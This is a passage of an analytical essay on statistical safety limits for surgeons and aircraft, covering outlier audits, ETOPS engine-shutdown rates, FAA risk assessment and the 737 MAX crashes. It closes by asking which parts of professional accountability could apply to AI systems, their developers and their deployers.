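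In principle, an average surgeon has about a 1 in 40 chance of crossing the upper alert line and a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing the upper alarm line. When deaths are few, the formula only approximates those odds. For 300 operations, an exact calculation gives an average surgeon about a 1 in 25 chance of at least 11 deaths, enough to cross the alert line, and about a 1 in 300 chance of at least 14, enough to cross the alarm line. To keep to the intended odds, the auditors would have to wait for 12 deaths before an alert and 16 before an alarm. HQIP's statisticians advised using methods suited to small samples in such cases.

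Even with accurate limits, testing hundreds of surgeons at once will flag some good ones. SCTS reports an August 2015 analysis of 282 heart surgeons. If all of them had been performing acceptably, about 7 would have reached at least alert level by chance. Fourteen did, so up to half of the flags may have been false. Alarms were more reliable. Two surgeons reached alarm level, compared with 0.28 expected by chance, so the likely share of false alarms was about one in seven. The audit also rated 7 surgeons better than expected, the same number chance would produce, so there was no good reason to think any of them was unusually skilled. SCTS's provisional results for 2014 to 2017 showed 13 surgeons at alert level and none at alarm level.

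These calculations account only for chance. A surgeon can also be an outlier because the risk model fails to capture an unusual caseload. Hospitals' results tend to vary more than chance can explain, and auditors sometimes widen the limits to allow for it. HQIP's statisticians accepted this but attributed the extra variation partly to poor data and incomplete risk adjustment, which auditors should keep trying to improve.

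The statisticians also advised that the choice of limits should depend on what happens to surgeons who cross them. If a flag leads only to a check of the records, it hardly matters that half the flagged surgeons are fine, but the same error rate would be intolerable if a flag meant suspension.

### From a flag to a restriction

HQIP's guidance covers hospitals and other organisations but not individual doctors. When a hospital in England appears to be at alarm level, the current version sets this timetable:

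| Step | Who acts | Working days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Check the data handling and the analysis | Audit team | 10 |
| Tell the hospital's lead clinician and supply the data | Audit's clinical lead | 5 |
| Reply in writing with any data errors or explanation | Hospital's lead clinician | 25 |
| Review the reply and confirm or cancel the alarm | Audit's clinical lead | 20 |
| Write to the chief executive and notify the regulator | Audit team | 5 |
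| Publish the result with the hospital's name | Audit team | By the report's publication date |

The first five steps total 65 working days, or 13 weeks, and more than half of that time is spent checking whether the numbers are right. Auditors publish the result without waiting for the hospital to finish investigating, and they post its response alongside or record that it gave none.

In 2017, alerts and alarms followed the same timetable up to publication, but alerts now get much lighter treatment. The auditors tell the clinical lead and, if the alert concerns deaths, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates English hospitals. The hospital should then look into the alert, but HQIP sets no deadline.

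If a hospital that should take part in an audit sends no data, that counts as an alarm and the process starts at the letter to the chief executive, so a hospital can't avoid scrutiny by not measuring.

An alarm does not by itself stop a hospital from operating on patients. CQC inspectors ask what the hospital has learned and follow its progress against any action plan, and the CQC can take regulatory action if it thinks this necessary. NHS England's performance framework also has a category for hospital trusts with persistent problems. HQIP's *What are outliers?* defines a persistent outlier as a trust at alarm level on the same measure in the latest four quarters and in the four before that.

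The professional bodies for heart specialists set out the procedure for individual consultants in the British Cardiovascular Society's *Maintaining Good Clinical Practice* (2015), a joint report they updated in 2019. After an alert, the hospital should review the consultant's whole practice, including private work and relations with colleagues. The societies insisted that an alert is a neutral event that carries no stigma. The Society for Cardiothoracic Surgery (SCTS) lists changes a hospital can make during the review, such as passing higher-risk patients to colleagues, limiting the surgeon to planned operations, or having a second consultant operate alongside the surgeon.

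When an alarm is confirmed, the hospital should bring in outside reviewers and the GMC's liaison adviser. Its medical director must then decide whether the surgeon may continue, continue under supervision, or stop temporarily or for good. If the hospital bars the surgeon from only some operations, someone must monitor the restriction, and colleagues who refer patients must know about it. The hospital should report a surgeon who refuses retraining to the GMC. It should obtain a formal external review before concluding that a surgeon cannot practise safely.

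Even when a surgeon's death rate reached alarm level, the societies allowed for two innocent explanations. The surgeon may have an exceptionally high-risk caseload, or may already have corrected the problem, since the figures go back three years.

There is little evidence on whether such reviews make surgeons better. New Zealand has a gentler scheme for joint replacement, which flags surgeons whose patients too often need a repeat operation. Under the orthopaedic association's policy (NZOA, 2025), a flagged surgeon reviews the results with a chosen peer, who reports to a professional committee. The scheme flagged 34 hip surgeons between 2018 and 2024, and 21 of them were no longer outliers by the end. Some of those would have improved anyway, because a run of bad luck tends to end. *Supporting orthopaedic surgeons to avoid or reverse negative outlier status* (NIHR Bristol BRC), which describes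 a planned British study of flagged joint surgeons, reports no earlier research on how outlier status affects a surgeon's practice or confidence.

### Who can still see a surgeon's results

The 2017 guidance is still online, but it no longer applies. HQIP wants auditors to follow the current version in full for every audit cycle that began after October 2025. Heart surgery, where the method developed, is no longer part of that programme. HQIP's *Heart* records that responsibility for the heart audits passed to another NHS body in June 2022. The cardiac societies' report was due for review in July 2021, and its policy of publicly naming surgeons at alarm level has lapsed.

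SCTS says that individual heart surgeons' results are no longer published. Its newer quality programme looks only at whole units, which review their outcomes every three months instead of waiting for three years of data. The programme covers strokes, kidney failure and wound infections as well as deaths. SCTS still posts the guidance for hospitals on alerts and alarms about individual surgeons. The NHS links page *Data on speciality treatments* still offers a search by consultant for heart surgery, but it seems to be out of date.

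Similarly, the National Vascular Registry still analyses each consultant's results for two operations but stopped publishing them in November 2024. Joint surgeons remain at least a partial exception, because the National Joint Registry's *NJR Surgeon and Hospital Profile* lists them by name. In private healthcare, advisers told PHIN, which publishes information on private hospitals, not to publish most outcome measures for individual consultants because the data were too poor for a valid comparison.

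Surgeon-level figures still exist. GIRFT's *National Consultant Information Programme (NCIP)* describes an NHS portal with results for more than 500 procedures in 13 surgical specialties. Only consultants and certain managers and clinical leads can use it, according to *New general surgery dashboard and data refresh for National Consultant Information Programme*, a notice from the bowel surgeons' association, ACPGBI. Those users include the responsible officers who decide whether to refer a doctor to the GMC.

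In 2026, a surgeon's results are usually available to the people who can restrict that surgeon but not to patients. This is defensible if the people with access act on the results. At Bristol, insiders had the figures and did not act on them, which is the best argument for letting outsiders see the results too.

### How many poor surgeons the limits miss

Because the limits allow for bad luck, they also miss some bad surgeons. A surgeon whose patients die at a rate of 4%, twice the expected rate, has about a two in three chance of reaching the alert limit of 11 deaths over 300 operations, and only a one in three chance of reaching the higher limit of 14. That leaves about a one in three chance of no alert at all, even though 300 operations is a large caseload in most specialties.

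*Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013) summarises a study by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine of how many surgeons do enough operations for their death rates to reveal poor performance. The researchers set a modest standard, a 60% chance of detecting a surgeon who is performing poorly. With three years of data, about three-quarters of surgeons met it for heart surgery and hip fractures, but only 17% did for bowel cancer and 9% for cancers of the gullet and stomach. A heart surgeon does around 100 operations a year, whereas the typical bowel cancer surgeon did about 10. Kate Walker, who led the study, warned that such low numbers lead to "false complacency".

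Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, reached similar conclusions from published NHS results for six kinds of surgery. For colon cancer, the median surgeon had 55 operations on record over three years, and 3% of patients died within 90 days. A surgeon with a true death rate of 9%, three times the average, had only about a 20% chance of being above the limit. It would take more than 200 operations to raise that chance to 90%. For hip replacement, where the death rate was 0.4%, fewer than 20% of surgeons with five times the average rate would be detected. In thyroid and weight-loss surgery, where fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 dies, a surgeon would probably not do enough operations in a whole career for a high death rate to be detected.

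The 20% figure is probably somewhat too pessimistic, because Harrison and colleagues used a demanding limit. Their method appears to require 7 deaths before an alert. With an average death rate of 3%, a limit of two standard deviations would trigger an alert at 5 deaths in 55 operations. A surgeon with a true death rate of 9% would reach that limit more than half the time, but a surgeon with a rate of 6%, twice the average, would still escape an alert about three times in four.

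An audit that finds no outliers is poor evidence of good surgery. In 2015 the national audit of bowel cancer found none among 784 surgeons (ACPGBI, 2016), but dozens of them could still have had double the average death rate.

A single death can be enough to flag a surgeon. David Spiegelhalter, the Cambridge statistician who led Understanding Uncertainty, considered a surgeon in a very safe specialty who has a blameless record until one patient dies. With n operations and a small risk p of death in each, the chance of at least one death is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very nearly n × p, the expected number of deaths. A single death therefore triggers an alert whenever the surgeon's expected number of deaths is below 1 in 40, or 0.025. For example, 30 thyroid operations at a risk of 0.08% give 0.024 expected deaths, just below that threshold.

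Spiegelhalter thought it fairly reasonable that a single death can flag some surgeons, although it looks harsh. A monitoring period usually lasts more than a year and a career less than 40, so one death can flag a surgeon only in fields where most surgeons never lose a patient. A death in such a field is unusual enough to deserve an investigation. He was more doubtful about publishing death rates in these fields, because one death could get a surgeon "named and shamed".

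Which surgeons are flagged as outliers also depends on the statistical method. Mao, Resnic and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in outlier surgeon assessment in the era of public reporting*, applied three accepted methods to the same 136 coronary bypass surgeons and found 3, 2 and 8 outliers. For valve replacement, the same methods flagged 1, 0 and 11 of 113 surgeons. The method most lenient towards surgeons was more consistent from one period to another, but it missed surgeons with few cases unless their results were extreme. Mao and colleagues observed that the choice of method often involves a trade-off between protecting patients and being fair to surgeons.

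Both British research teams recommended measuring events more common than death, and judging rare events by hospital instead of by surgeon. Harrison and colleagues also favoured monitoring each case as results come in. Pooling a hospital's results gives the audit more power to detect a bad unit, but it can hide a bad surgeon among good colleagues. Harrison and colleagues accepted this and suggested that regular appraisal and feedback from co-workers would be better ways to find such a surgeon.

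### Whether publishing death rates saved lives

New York State is the best-known test of publishing surgical results. Its health department began collecting risk-adjusted results for coronary bypass surgery in 1989, published them by hospital from 1990, and released results for individual surgeons after the newspaper Newsday sued for them. Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, reported that the risk-adjusted death rate fell 41%, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. The raw death rate fell less, from 3.52% to 2.78%. Most of the reported improvement therefore depends on patients having become sicker, and hospitals that know the state will publish their results have a reason to record every risk factor they can find.

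Death rates after heart surgery were falling elsewhere too. *Statewide Quality Improvement Initiatives and Mortality After Cardiac Surgery* (1997), by William Ghali and colleagues, found a comparable fall in Massachusetts, which published no report cards. However, Eric Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths within 30 days among elderly bypass patients fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally from 1987 to 1992.

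Many surgeons thought the report cards led their colleagues to turn away the sickest patients. In a survey of New York heart surgeons by Joshua Burack and colleagues (1999), 62% said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year, mainly because of public reporting. Peterson and colleagues found no sign of this in the elderly population as a whole. After publication began, fewer New Yorkers left the state for surgery, and elderly heart attack patients became more likely to get a bypass.

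Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, followed elderly heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery. This is a better test than counting only operations, which misses the patients whom surgeons turn away. They compared New York and Pennsylvania, which both had report cards, with other states. After the report cards were published, surgeons in the two states operated on healthier patients, and sicker patients had worse outcomes and cost more to treat. They concluded that the report cards did harm overall, at least in the short run, though they also found that patients were being matched to hospitals better.

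British evidence is more reassuring. Bridgewater, Grayson and colleagues (2007) studied more than 25,000 bypass patients in northwest England between 1997 and 2005, a period in which heart surgeons' results became public. The death rate fell from 2.4% to 1.8% while patients' predicted risk rose, and the researchers found no drop in the number of high-risk operations. As in New York, they could not tell how much of the fall was due to publishing the results, and they did not follow patients who never reached surgery.

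These studies leave it uncertain whether publication saved lives, but they give good reason to think that some very sick patients missed out on an operation because of it. The case for collecting the figures is stronger than the case for publishing them for each surgeon, since hospitals can investigate an alarm without making it public. Surgeons may still avoid high-risk patients if they fear the investigation itself, especially when they do not trust the risk adjustment.

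SCTS responded to this danger by changing how it assigned responsibility. Two consultants can operate together on a high-risk patient, and the result then counts towards the unit's figures instead of either surgeon's. The team must agree to this and record the decision before the day of surgery, and both surgeons must be present throughout. SCTS accepts that raw death rates may rise as hospitals take on patients whom a lone surgeon might have refused. The arrangement also removes some of the hardest operations from each surgeon's own record.

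## Numerical safety limits for engines and aircraft types

Many surgeons do too few operations for anyone to tell from their death rates whether they operated badly or were unlucky. A successful type of jet engine runs for millions of hours a year, and every copy has the same design, so engineers can measure its failure rate fairly precisely. Aviation authorities deal with pilots individually but use numerical safety limits for engines and aircraft types. The firmest of these limits govern how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport.

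### Engine shutdowns and distance from an airport

An airliner with two engines can fly safely if one engine fails, but not if both do. The United States therefore requires twins to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at single-engine speed, unless the FAA has approved them for *extended operations* (ETOPS). The FAA began approving flights up to 120 minutes away in 1985 and has since allowed longer distances, so twins now make most ocean crossings. It first approves the combination of aircraft and engine, and then each airline that wants to fly it on these routes.

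The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, an appendix to its design rules, limits the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns to 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, 0.02 for up to 180 minutes, and 0.01 beyond that. The FAA uses a rolling 12-month rate, and the manufacturer normally needs a record of at least 250,000 engine-hours across the world fleet. A manufacturer whose rate is between 0.02 and 0.05 must also list the changes that would bring it down to 0.02. The FAA can make exceptions. A new aircraft can also qualify with little or no service record if the manufacturer tests it heavily and designs the engines to achieve the lower rates.

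The limits are stricter for longer diversions because the second engine has more time to fail. Suppose one engine stops when the aircraft is as far from an airport as its approval allows. At a rate of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the other engine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a two-hour diversion. The chance is about 1 in 17,000 for a three-hour diversion at a rate of 0.02, and 1 in 20,000 for a five-hour diversion at 0.01.

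If a world fleet had 500 twin-engine aircraft that each flew 4,000 hours a year, its 1,000 engines would run for a total of 4 million hours a year. A limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours would allow 80 shutdowns a year. Even if all 80 happened at the maximum distance from a diversion airport, the second engine would fail during the diversion only about once in 200 years.

That calculation assumes that the two engines fail independently, which is not always true. In 1983, mechanics left the oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet, and all three stopped on a flight from Miami. The crew restarted one and landed. ETOPS rules normally bar airlines from working on both engines in the same maintenance visit if a mistake could disable them. If an airline can't avoid it, it must use a different technician for each engine or have a second qualified person supervise.

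Most engine shutdowns hurt nobody. Regulators can enforce a limit on them because these warning events are fairly common, while disasters are rare. The British researchers recommended a similar approach for surgery. The nearest equivalent for an AI system would be a limit on its error rate, not its harm rate.

### When the shutdown rate exceeds the limit

A manufacturer gets the approval only if it meets the limit or shows how changes would meet it. Exceeding the limit later has milder consequences. Under the federal regulation 14 CFR 21.4 (reproduced by CustomsMobile), manufacturers must report the world fleet's shutdown rate every month, or every quarter if the record is good. They must also investigate any shutdown caused by the design and send airlines the instructions needed to keep the rate at or below the limit.

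Airlines have their own, mostly looser limits, which appear in CustomsMobile's *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS*. The table applies both sets of limits to the fleet of 500 and to an airline that operates 20 of those aircraft. It omits a special rule for the North Pacific.

| Distance from an airport | World limit per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns a year allowed, 500 aircraft | Airline's limit per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns a year that exceed it, 20 aircraft |
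|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 200 | 0.05 | 9 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 80 | 0.03 | 5 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 40 | 0.02 | 4 |

An airline that exceeds its limit must review its whole operation for common causes and systemic errors. It must report the investigation and any necessary corrections to the FAA within 30 days. Whatever its rate, it must also report each unplanned shutdown within 96 hours, find the cause and take corrective action that the FAA accepts.

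Neither regulation ends an approval automatically. To end one, the FAA would have to use its general powers, for example by amending the airline's authorisation or issuing an *airworthiness directive*, a binding order to correct or restrict a type of aircraft. In April 2018 it ordered Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines to stay within 140 minutes of an airport. Some had previously been allowed to fly up to 330 minutes away. Compressor blades in these engines could crack, and if one engine failed, a long diversion at high power might break the other. The 787s stayed in service but had to fly closer to land, a restriction similar to those hospitals place on surgeons.

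It makes sense for exceeding the airline's limit to lead to an investigation, because a small airline can exceed it by chance, just as a surgeon with few patients can have poor results by chance. If the engines' true rate is 0.01, an airline with 20 aircraft still has about a 1 in 13 chance of four or more shutdowns in a year. An airline with only five aircraft would exceed the strictest limit at its first shutdown.

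### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

The limit for aircraft systems is far lower. Under 14 CFR 25.1309, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable", and no single fault may cause it. FAA guidance defines "extremely improbable" as a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight-hour.

Regulators derived this figure from accident history. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators therefore set a ceiling of one such accident per ten million hours for all system failures combined. They then assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 different ways to fail catastrophically and divided the ceiling equally among them. An aircraft that meets the target for all 100 could therefore still have a catastrophic system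 failure every ten million hours.

The ETOPS limits apply to shutdowns that have happened, but the one-in-a-billion target applies to a prediction. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts and the combinations of failures that would bring the aircraft down. Nobody can confirm the prediction by observing the fleet, because the 500 aircraft in the example fly 2 million hours a year and would need 500 years to reach a billion. Ten years without a catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence that they meet the target. A single catastrophe in that time is much stronger evidence that they don't, because the chance of that particular failure would be only 2% if the prediction were right. Engineers should then suspect an error in their calculation.

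The target helps a regulator decide whether to approve a design, but it helps little in deciding what to do about a fault in aircraft already in service. According to the FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, a draft policy statement, the agency had no formal method for most such faults before 2011. Its engineers relied on judgement and, very loosely, on the guidance for new designs.

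### Estimating how many people a fault will kill

The method the FAA adopted in 2011, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), produces the two figures described earlier, the risk across the fleet and the risk to an individual. An engineer traces the events that could lead from the fault to an *unsafe outcome*, such as a crash or a runway overrun, and then calculates:

Fleet risk = expected occurrences of the fault × probability that an occurrence leads to the unsafe outcome × severity

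Individual risk = occurrences per flight-hour × the same probability × severity

For fleet risk, engineers calculate the expected number of occurrences by multiplying the fault's frequency by the total hours the affected aircraft have left to fly. Severity is the average number of deaths per unsafe outcome. For individual risk, severity is the chance that a given person on board dies. If a part wears out with age, engineers replace the constant frequency with one that rises over time.

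The FAA has proposed a new version of its manual. According to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), a notice from a trade association for aircraft parts makers, the agency put the draft out for comment in March 2025. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* is still marked as a draft, with a blank where the issue date should go, so it does not seem to have replaced the 2011 version yet. The draft gives these guideline values:

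| What the FAA estimates | Guideline value |
|---|---|
| Deaths over the fleet's remaining life if nobody has to correct the fault | 3 |
| A person's risk of death per flight-hour if nobody has to correct the fault | 1 in 10 million |
| Deaths while the correction is under way | 3, or 1 if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident |
| A person's risk per flight-hour during the correction, at which the FAA should consider urgent action | 1 in 1 million |
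| A person's risk per flight-hour during the correction, above which the aircraft should not carry airline passengers at all | 1 in 100,000 |

For aircraft that hold fewer than 150 people, the FAA counts *weighted events* instead of deaths. A crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and one that kills a quarter of them counts as 0.25. The guideline is 0.02 events, equivalent to 3 deaths on an aircraft carrying 150 people.

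Suppose the 500 aircraft from the ETOPS example have 20 years left and carry 200 people each. They will fly another 40 million hours, and a valve that jams once per million hours will jam 40 times. If 1 jam in 100 leads to a crash landing, the fleet can expect 0.4 crash landings. If each crash landing kills a quarter of the people on board, or 50 people, the fleet risk is 20 deaths. This is well above 3, so the FAA would probably order a repair. The individual risk is one in a million, times 1 in 100, times a quarter, or 1 in 400 million per flight-hour. Leaving the valve unrepaired would probably be indefensible, even though the risk is too small to give any one passenger much reason to worry.

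The expected deaths are one a year, so under the guideline of 3 the FAA and the airlines have at most three years to finish the repair. If the valve had already caused one catastrophic airline accident, the draft would allow at most one year. In either case, the FAA wants the repair done as soon as is reasonably practical.

A fault in a small fleet can have the opposite result. Ten old aircraft of the same size might have only 20,000 hours left between them and a part that fails once in 10,000 hours. If each failure is as dangerous as a jammed valve, the expected number of deaths is 1, below the guideline. But a passenger's risk is 1 in 4 million per flight-hour, more than twice the individual guideline.

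The FAA tells its engineers to use their best estimate of a risk without inflating it for safety, because exaggerated risks would divert staff from worse problems. If a fault has never happened in service, they can estimate its frequency as 0.693 divided by the hours flown, which is the rate at which the fleet would have had an even chance of seeing no failures. A best estimate is reasonable for ranking hundreds of faults, but it is too low about as often as it is too high, and that matters a great deal if the only question is whether to let an aircraft fly.

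Non-fatal injuries have no guideline value because they vary too much in kind, so FAA managers decide about them case by case. A regulator that borrowed this method for AI would have to set guideline values for these injuries, since many AI systems injure people far more often than they kill them.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered airline service in May 2017, had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had removed references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct an unwanted activation and therefore rated it as less than catastrophic, so the one-in-a-billion target did not apply.

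Boeing had reason to doubt that assumption. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to react to that type of failure in about four seconds. The main account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, who found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

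On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive that required airlines to tell pilots how to regain control if the tail's horizontal surfaces moved by themselves. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, pointed out that the directive did not mention MCAS.

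FAA engineers completed a TARAM analysis on 3 December. They estimated that, even with the directive in force, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people, if Boeing did not fix MCAS. They expected the fleet to grow to 4,800 aircraft and fly for 30 years. The 2011 handbook's guideline for a passenger fleet was 0.02 weighted events, so the estimated risk was hundreds of times higher than the guideline. The FAA had already decided that the software must change, but it still had to decide whether the MAX could fly in the meantime.

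The estimate assumed that only 1 crew in 100 would fail to cope when MCAS activated wrongly. The predicted number of crashes is proportional to that rate, so assuming 1 in 10 would have raised the prediction to about 150. The House staff thought the 1-in-100 assumption far too optimistic, given what had happened to Boeing's test pilot. One pilot's result cannot establish a failure rate, but it should have prompted tests with more pilots.

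The FAA's review board in Seattle considered the analysis on 11 December. The agency expected Boeing to have new software by July 2019 and let the MAX keep flying. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, later said the analysis was meant to help decide how quickly to require the fix. The industry magazine Aerospace America reported that he told Congress the agency had believed the emergency directive was enough. Boeing said its own TARAM analysis agreed with the FAA's conclusions. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended relying on pilots in the meantime, telling the House staff that "pilots are part of the system".

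The House staff described the estimate as one fatal crash every two years. That is the average over the fleet's whole life, and in December 2018 Boeing had not yet built most of the 4,800 aircraft. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one crash for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. The House report's delivery figures suggest that roughly 280 were flying when the FAA finished its analysis, with the number growing by about one a day. At that rate, the chance of a crash before July was about 1 in 40. This makes the decision easier to understand, but it was still a 1 in 40 chance of killing nearly 200 people, and the risk would have been higher if fewer than 99 crews in 100 coped.

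The FAA and Boeing showed little sign of urgency over the next three months. In February 2019 Bahrami and other officials described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Bahrami later said he was not familiar with the details of the TARAM analysis, and the House staff never learned which senior FAA officials had known of it. In January Boeing told the FAA that MCAS did not affect the knowledge or skills pilots needed, and it proposed only the lightest form of training, in which pilots read written material. Boeing delivered nearly 150 aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387.

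On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. MCAS had again pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. By the FAA's estimate, the chance of a crash between 3 December and that day was about 1 in 100. The second crash was therefore strong evidence that crews were much less likely to cope with such a failure than the FAA had assumed.

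Other countries began grounding the MAX the next day, while the FAA issued a notice that allowed it to keep flying, saying it lacked enough evidence that the aircraft was unsafe. The agency completed another TARAM analysis on 12 March and grounded the MAX on 13 March, after satellite tracking and wreckage showed similarities to the Lion Air crash. The grounding lasted until November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors, and the FAA required pilots to train for its failure in a simulator.

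### Whether a number should ground an aircraft

After the crashes, the National Academies reviewed TARAM, and in 2022 its committee found that the basic formulas were reasonable but that the FAA used the results poorly. The FAA compared a single best estimate with the guideline, and at most varied one input at a time. The committee wanted a range around each estimate. If the whole range is above or below the guideline, the decision is fairly clear, but if the range includes the guideline, the committee said the FAA should gather more data or rely more on other protections, such as backup systems. For the MAX, even a modest range for how many crews would fail would have changed the assessment.

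The committee also found that the FAA had no documented process for independently checking the estimates or the decisions based on them. The handbook was a decade old, its accident rates came from 2002 to 2006, and the agency had only one TARAM expert left. The new draft partly addresses these problems by recommending that analysts try high and low values when an input is very uncertain, and it specifically mentions the reliability of human responses. But it still asks for a single best estimate and advises against setting every uncertain input to its worst value at once.

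The National Academies agreed with the FAA that the head of the agency should decide whether to ground aircraft, and that no fixed figure should dictate the decision. The FAA's draft likewise describes the guideline values as "not risk thresholds that limit or compel safety action". This is hard to reconcile with the FAA's own table, under which aircraft should not carry airline passengers for any period if the risk is above 1 in 100,000 per hour. In practice, that figure is a threshold for removing aircraft from service, though officials may override it.

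There are good reasons for this discretion. An estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten, and a fixed threshold would make it look more certain than it is. Automatic grounding would also give manufacturers and officials a strong reason to choose inputs that keep the estimate just below the threshold. Grounding can itself cause harm if passengers drive instead or airlines bring back older aircraft. Some dangers also need action before anyone has estimated the risk, which the FAA's rules already allow.

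The MAX provides another argument for discretion, because a fixed limit on individual risk would not have grounded it. If each aircraft flew about 3,000 hours a year, the December estimate came to one crash in 29 million flight-hours, a lower risk than the most cautious individual guideline requires. If every crew had failed, instead of 1 in 100, the estimate would have been one crash in 290,000 hours. That calls for urgent action, but it is still about a third of the risk at which the FAA says passenger flights should stop. The actual record was similar, with two crashes in roughly 800,000 fleet hours, or one per 400,000. The FAA was right to ground the MAX in March 2019, even though the risk was well below that limit.

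A limit on total deaths would have worked better. On the same rough figures, the expected number of deaths after 3 December would have reached 1 around the start of February, five weeks before the Ethiopian crash. The new draft uses 1 death as its guideline when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophe, but the 2011 table had no such guideline. Expected deaths would have reached the table's general guideline of 3 in early May, two months before the FAA expected the new software. The FAA may have used different inputs and reached a later date. Even so, a threshold that accounts for a previous crash could have forced a new decision before the second crash.

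Discretion failed in this case, perhaps partly because the FAA Administrator never used it. The House staff could not establish that the analysis reached the Administrator. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said that the agency had "rolled the dice" with passengers' safety, according to PBS's *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix* (2019). The evidence is at least as consistent with officials trusting their interim remedy too much as with the deliberate gamble he implied. The National Academies responded that the Administrator and senior staff must know and understand the results for any fault with serious consequences. This is sensible but weak, because an Administrator who knows the results can still delay acting on them.

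A better rule would require a decision once an estimate passed the guideline, but leave the choice to officials. The head of the FAA would have a few days to ground the aircraft, restrict it, or publish reasons for letting it fly, and could no longer let it fly simply by doing nothing. ETOPS's 30-day report and British surgical audit's timetable for alarms are modest versions of this.

The rule should also require evidence that any interim remedy works. After Lion Air, the remedy was a reminder to pilots, and nobody measured how many would cope. The FAA could have tested 30 ordinary airline crews in a suitable simulator without warning them what to expect. If 1 crew in 10 could not cope, there was a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 would have lost the aircraft. The test would have taken a few weeks of the three months the FAA had.

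## Which parts of a surgeon's accountability carry over to software

When a regulator suspends a surgeon, the decision protects the next patient, warns other surgeons and shows an injured family that somebody has acted. Grounding the 737 MAX also protected passengers, but an aircraft can't learn from being grounded, and the families had to look to Boeing for an explanation. AI systems resemble the aircraft in this respect, so a regulator who wants the effects of a surgeon's suspension has to decide which to seek from the system, which from its developer and which from its deployer.

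### What a sanction can achieve

| Purpose | Acting on the AI system | Acting on the developer | Acting on the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect patients | Restriction or withdrawal stops the harm | An order to repair the fault or stop supply | An order to stop using the system or supervise it |
| Deter | No effect | Fines and lost sales | Fines and lost contracts |
| Punish | Makes no sense unless software can suffer | Possible if someone was at fault | Possible if someone was at fault |
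| Prompt retraining | Works, but needs checking | Better testing and design | Better training for staff |
| Keep public trust | Helps only while the system is unsafe | Penalties for concealment | Penalties for careless use |
| Answer the injured | Cannot do it | Explain the fault and pay | Explain why it used the system and pay |

Protection carries over best. A suspended surgeon may look for work elsewhere, but a developer that runs its system on its own computers can stop every copy at once, unless it has published the model for others to download.

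Punishment does not carry over to the system itself. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined docking an intelligent machine's wages, restraining it, damaging it or destroying it. He argued that none of these would count as punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy. If such a machine later turned out to be innocent, we would have seriously wronged it and would owe it recompense, but nobody thinks this way about a diagnostic tool that has been withdrawn.

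Sanctions meant to maintain public trust are harder to apply to software. A British tribunal can suspend a doctor who is safe to practise in order to maintain confidence in the profession, as it did with Bawa-Garba. Suppose a developer hid a dangerous fault in a diagnostic tool and later repaired it. Withdrawing the repaired tool would express disapproval but deprive patients of something they could now use safely, whereas a fine would penalise the developer instead.

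Injured patients usually want to know what happened and why. A surgeon can answer from memory, though imperfectly. A chatbot can also produce an explanation, but a reader of Masley's article objected that the explanation may have no connection to what the software computed. The developer can examine the records, and the deployer can say why it chose the system and who should have been checking it. Together they could give a fuller account than many surgeons, if they are required to keep the records and hand them over.

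### Whether a computer can be held accountable

According to the old slide that people shared after the Waymo accident, a computer must never make a management decision because it cannot be held accountable. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces the slide to a 1979 internal IBM training course, though the evidence is thin. Someone found the page among their father's work documents, but a flood later destroyed it, and IBM could not find it in its archives.

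Software cannot be held accountable if accountability means suffering punishment or giving an honest account of one's reasons. It can still be allowed to make decisions, because people can answer for the decisions they hand to it. When a hospital lets software choose who gets an urgent scan, that choice to use software is a management decision, and the hospital's managers are accountable for it.

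Masley also disputes the premise. He regards social punishment as a clumsy way to improve behaviour, and thinks we have better ways with computers. A company can watch everything its software does, rewrite it and scrap it for a slightly faster replacement, all of which would be monstrous to do to an employee. People get much more leniency. In Florida, he points out, a drunk driver who kills someone can eventually drive again if they had no earlier drink-driving offence.

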